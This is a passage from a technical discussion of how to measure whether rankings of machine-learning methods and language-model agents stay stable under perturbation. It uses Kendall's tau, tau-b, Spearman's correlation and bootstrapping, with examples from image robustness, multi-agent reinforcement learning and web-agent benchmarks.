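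| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial (trains on attacked images) | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin (keeps boundaries away from the data) plus adversarial | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin for several distance measures | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the five methods at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. A paper that tested only one of these sizes could have reported it as the best method or nearly the worst. All three sizes are within the range that papers on this dataset typically test, which goes up to 10/255. Yet 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed gave results for only one size.

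Whether two robustness curves cross can also depend on how the tester measures severity. Changing the distance measure stretches the curves of different linear classifiers by different amounts, so two curves may cross under one measure and not under the other. Something similar could happen with teams if a tester states a bandwidth limit in bits per step instead of as a percentage of each method's normal traffic. Compared with the percentage limit, the fixed limit would be milder for methods that send short messages and harsher for those that send long ones.

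### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of methods at a time. With n methods there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

tau = (C − D) / N

Five methods form ten pairs. Between 1/255 and 4/255, robust-loss training overtakes two methods and the combined method overtakes one. This reverses three pairs and leaves seven in the same order, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4.

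Spearman's correlation instead uses the number of places d that each method moves:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

| Sizes compared | Reversed pairs | Tau | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 and 4/255 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1/255 and 8/255 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4/255 and 8/255 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Because Spearman's correlation squares each method's change in rank, one method that falls six places counts as much as 36 methods that each move one place. Tau is easier to interpret, since a tau of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs of methods kept their order.

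Both coefficients depend on which methods are compared. Standard training ranks last at every size, which adds four pairs whose order never changes. Without it, the three values of tau fall to 0, −0.33 and 0.67. Including a very weak baseline can therefore make a ranking look more stable.

Some pairs may have equal scores. Tau-b allows for this by removing the pairs tied in each ranking, T₁ and T₂, from the denominator:

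tau-b = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁) · (N − T₂)]

AgentPerturb, the study of language models working with faulty information, provides an example with ten models, which form 45 pairs. On APEX-Agents, 34 pairs keep their order under perturbation, 10 are reversed, and one (Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max) is tied in clean conditions. Tau-b is therefore 24 / √(44 × 45) = 0.54. Six of the ten reversals involve DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which falls from first to seventh. Without that model, tau-b would be 0.76.

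Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, although someone who will deploy only one method cares little about the order of the rest. A simple alternative is to check whether the clean winner is still first. However, a yes-or-no answer treats a narrow defeat like a collapse. It is more informative to report how many points a user would lose by trusting the clean ranking:

cost of choosing by clean score = best P(σ) − P(σ) of the clean winner

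For APEX-Agents this is 80.6 − 47.0 = 33.6 points, because GPT-5.6-Sol does best under the faults. In the image test, someone who chose adversarial training for its result at 1/255 would get 19 points more error at 8/255 than with robust-loss training. This measure ignores every method below first place, so it helps little if the winner is too expensive and the user needs the second-best method.

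The crossing severity, where two curves meet, is the most practical of these measures for choosing between two methods. Linear interpolation between the tested sizes puts the crossing of adversarial training and robust-loss training at about 1.9/255, so robust-loss training is the better choice only for a user who expects larger changes than that. The crossing severity is harder to use with many methods, because ten methods have 45 pairs of curves, and each pair may cross several times or not at all. It also doesn't show how far apart the curves move after they cross, and it is imprecise when they meet at a shallow angle.

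### Changes that chance would produce

Tau can be tested against two null hypotheses. The first is that the clean and disturbed rankings are unrelated, so every order is equally likely, and a high tau is evidence against it. The second is that the true order never changes and the rankings differ only because of sampling error. A low tau is evidence against this second hypothesis.

When few methods are compared, unrelated rankings can easily agree by chance. Five methods have 120 possible orders, and 29 of them give a tau of at least 0.4, so unrelated rankings would reach that value 24% of the time. Bansal and Gangwani recommend reporting rank stability whenever a paper compares three or more methods, but with only three, unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six, so even a perfect result is weak evidence. With ten methods, unrelated rankings would reach the APEX-Agents value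 of 0.54 only about 2% of the time.

Testing whether the order stays the same is usually more relevant than testing whether clean and disturbed performance are related, since most people already expect them to be. Suppose that five methods have true scores of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 in both conditions, and that each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. Any two adjacent methods will appear in the wrong order in 12% of tests, so two tests will disagree about them 21% of the time. The average tau between the tests is about 0.82 even though the true scores are identical, so a measured tau of 0.8 would not indicate instability.

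In this example, the middle method takes part in 0.46 reversals on average, compared with 0.23 for the method at either end, because it has close rivals on both sides. Real scores are often bunched in the middle, which makes the difference larger. If the rankings are unrelated, the pattern is the opposite. A method that starts first or last then moves two places on average, while one that starts in the middle moves only 1.2 because it cannot move as far. Judging every method's movement by the same standard is therefore misleading. A rank-matched null model compares a method's movement with the movement expected by chance from the same starting rank.

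The method with the highest clean score is likely to drop a little, because the highest of several noisy scores is often a lucky one. The four best clean scores on APEX-Agents lie between 81 and 88. Each of the 25 tasks is worth 4 points, so fewer than two tasks separate first place from fourth. However, luck cannot easily explain a drop as large as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41 points. Its clean score has a standard error of at most 6.5 points. Even if we allow a generous 10 points for the standard error of the disturbed score, the drop is more than three times the combined error.

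Testers can estimate a margin of error for the ranks by bootstrapping them. For AgentPerturb, they would resample whole tasks and rank the ten models again in both conditions after each draw. They could then report how often each model came first or the range of ranks it held in 95% of the draws. GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 0.3 points apart under the faults, so each would probably come first in a large share of draws.

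The average tau across these draws tends to underestimate the true agreement, because every draw adds new noise to scores that were already noisy. Running the clean test twice with fresh episodes, or with fresh training runs if the comparison is between algorithms, better shows how much sampling alone changes the order. If the two clean rankings agree with a tau of only 0.8, a tau of 0.75 between the clean and disturbed rankings is no cause for concern.

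The conclusion from the CIFAR-10 results depends on which hypothesis the tester chooses. A tau of 0.4 among five methods is compatible with unrelated rankings, but the results still show a clear change in the order of two of the networks. Adversarial training beats robust-loss training by 5 points at 1/255 and loses by 11 at 4/255. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of these differences is about 0.7 points, so the reversal is real for the two networks tested. It may not hold for the training methods in general, because each is represented by a single network. The attacks may also have worked less well against some networks than others, and more test images would not correct that.

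### Ties at both ends

Rankings are least informative when a test is so easy that every method succeeds or so hard that every method fails. AgentComm-Bench has both problems. Its communicating strategies tie in clean conditions, and all five navigation strategies tie when bandwidth collapses completely. Its protocol compares the ranking in clean conditions with the ranking at maximum severity, the two conditions where ties are most likely.

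Bansal and Gangwani describe how the ranks change but do not give a coefficient. Calculating tau-b from their scores would not have helped much:

| Task and impairment | What happens to the ranking | Tau-b with the clean ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 80% packet loss | ResilientComm moves ahead of the strategies it tied with | 0.76 |
| Navigation, no bandwidth | All five strategies tie | Undefined |
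| Perception, corrupted content | No-Comm moves from a tie to first place | Undefined |
| Search, worst stale memory | No-Comm moves from last place to first | −1 |

Under packet loss, no strategy overtakes one that was ahead of it, but tau-b is below 1 because a tie is broken. In perception, the silent team's lead under corrupted content is one of the largest changes in the benchmark, but tau-b is undefined because all five strategies had the same clean score. The tau-b of −1 for search is calculated by treating the four communicating strategies as tied in both conditions. Search is the clearest reversal of the four, but the preprint's discussion of rankings does not mention it.

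The results still support Bansal and Gangwani's conclusion that the best strategy depends on the impairment. Sending each message twice is the best choice for random packet loss in navigation, while turning communication off is best for corrupted content in perception.

Methods are usually easiest to tell apart at intermediate severities. ResilientComm's navigation lead over Full-Comm is zero without packet loss, 31.1 points at 40% loss and 11.9 points at 80%. It should return to zero when every message is lost.

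Scripted strategies can tie exactly, but learned ones rarely do. Small random differences put them in some order even when they are equally good, so tau drifts towards zero and the ranking looks unstable. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide an example of methods converging at both ends. They propose a training method called LEICA, which gives agents an extra reward for actions that influence how their opponents respond later. They compared it with MAPPO in simulated battles based on StarCraft, using five scenarios and eight training seeds for each. Some of the opponents' strategies and starting distances were familiar from training, and others were new. To disturb the teams, they replaced a share of the agents' actions with random ones. The win rates, with undisturbed results from the study's main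 experiment, were:

| Random actions | LEICA, familiar | MAPPO, familiar | LEICA, new | MAPPO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 19.7% |
| 10% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |

When 40% of actions are random, LEICA no longer has a clear advantage over MAPPO. Neither method ever wins in the new settings. In the familiar ones, LEICA leads by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.1. MAPPO has not overtaken LEICA, but the results no longer show which method is better.

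Kim and colleagues also made some of the opponents' actions random, which makes the battles easier. In familiar settings, LEICA leads by 43.5 points when 10% of these actions are random, but by only 0.8 points when 40% are, because both methods then win about 96% of the time. Testing only at the 40% level would have shown no clear winner in familiar settings in either experiment.

### Evidence from larger comparisons

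Li and colleagues' study of learned teams included enough models to show how the link between clean and disturbed performance changes with severity. For different disturbances, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' clean scores and their scores under the disturbance, then compared it with the share of performance that the disturbance destroyed. The correlation weakened as that share rose, and the relationship was nearly linear (r = 0.85). The corresponding r for recovery after the disturbance was 0.76.

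The 0.85 measures how consistently the link between clean and disturbed scores weakens as conditions get worse, not how well clean scores predict disturbed ones.

Pearson's correlation also differs from a rank coefficient because it uses the scores themselves. A few models that failed to learn the task would score badly in both conditions and could produce a high correlation even if the order of the good models changed completely. Severe disturbances may have the opposite effect by pushing many models close to the minimum score, where much of the remaining difference between them is random. Part of the weakening in the correlation may therefore come from this compression rather than from methods overtaking one another.

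The evidence of a real change in order is clearer when the disturbance affects actions. Across all three algorithms, clean scores are a poor predictor of performance under disturbed actions, because MADDPG tolerates these disturbances better than MAPPO and HAPPO do. When Li and colleagues left MADDPG out, the correlation between clean and disturbed scores was at least 0.69. Clean scores are therefore somewhat reliable for tuning a MAPPO team, but not for choosing between MADDPG and MAPPO.

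The ranking changes more in Kim and colleagues' main experiment. In its biggest version, teams trained on 30 combinations of opponent strategy and starting distance and then faced 10 new ones. Among eight methods (leaving out a variant of LEICA with a hand-specified setting), tau between the familiar and new rankings is only 0.29. LAIES falls from second place to sixth as its win rate drops from 57.2% to 14.0%. SHAQ rises from seventh to second because its win rate drops only from 33.3% to 24.6%. LEICA is first in both rankings, so anyone who used the familiar results to pick the best method would have chosen correctly.

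The same question arises for single agents that use websites. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, gave eight language models 149 tasks on ten simulated sites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. They scored the share of checkpoints passed within each task and repeated every task under six disturbances, each at one fixed severity. Tau-b with the clean ranking follows from their scores:

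| Condition | Average score | Best model | Tau-b with the clean ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | o4-mini | |
| Cluttered page code | 49.8% | o4-mini | 0.93 |
| Actions that randomly fail | 46.1% | o4-mini | 0.86 |
| Distorted layout | 45.8% | o4-mini | 0.79 |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0% | o4-mini | 0.79 |
| Double clicks needed, with instructions | 31.3% | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.64 |
| Double clicks needed, without instructions | 26.2% | o4-mini | 0.62 |

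The rankings agree less as the average score falls, which resembles Li and colleagues' result for learned teams. But these disturbances differ in kind as well as severity, so the differences in kind may explain part of the pattern.

Some of the changes in rank also reflect small differences in score. When the site explains that users must double-click, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtakes o4-mini by 39.4% to 38.3%, which could easily be chance with 149 tasks. Without the explanation, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both lose 32.1 points, but GPT-5.2 falls from fourth place to seventh and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from third to fourth. GPT-5.2 falls further because several models score just above it. Claude Opus 4.5's rise is more convincing. It trails GPT-5.2 by half a point in clean conditions but leads by 10 points when the site explains the double-click rule.

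Across these studies, tau is a poor guide to how much a user would lose by choosing the clean winner:

| Comparison | Tau-b | New rank of the original winner | Points lost by choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risse and colleagues, 1/255 and 8/255 | 0.20 | 4th of 5 | 19 |
| Kim and colleagues, familiar and new settings | 0.29 | 1st of 8 | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues, APEX-Agents | 0.54 | 7th of 10 | 33.6 |
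| Bai and colleagues, double clicks with instructions | 0.64 | 3rd of 8 | 1.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, Toolathlon | 0.93 | 1st of 10 | 0 |

The performance given up by choosing the method with the best clean score is largest at a middling tau, and it is zero at one of the lowest tau values. A paper that reports tau should therefore also report this loss.

### Stable rankings of fragile methods

A ranking does not show how much performance the methods lose. If a disturbance halves every method's score, the order is unchanged and tau is 1. In Xu and colleagues' results, tau-b between the clean and perturbed rankings is 0.93 on Toolathlon, where no model overtakes one that was ahead of it, but only 0.54 on APEX-Agents. Yet the models lost a larger share of their average clean score on Toolathlon (26.4%) than on APEX-Agents (21.8%).

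A ranking can be unstable even when none of the methods is fragile. If ten methods all score between 89% and 90% in clean conditions and between 88% and 89% under disturbance, their order may change completely while all ten remain usable.

Researchers can also rank methods by performance drop instead of score, and may then get a quite different answer about whether the ranking holds. The ten models in AgentPerturb, ranked by normalised performance drop, had almost unrelated orders on the two benchmarks (tau = 0.07). Kimi-K3, for example, had the smallest drop on APEX-Agents but only the sixth smallest on Toolathlon. Researchers who report a stable ranking therefore need to specify what they ranked and which conditions they compared.

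Someone choosing a method may also need a minimum level of performance. In Bai and colleagues' test, o4-mini ranks first in five of the six disturbed conditions, so a user could reasonably choose it from the clean results. But if the job requires passing at least half of the checkpoints, o4-mini is good enough only under the four milder disturbances. When sites require double clicks with no visible instruction to do so, it is still the best of the eight models but passes 33.7% of checkpoints, while human participants pass all of them.
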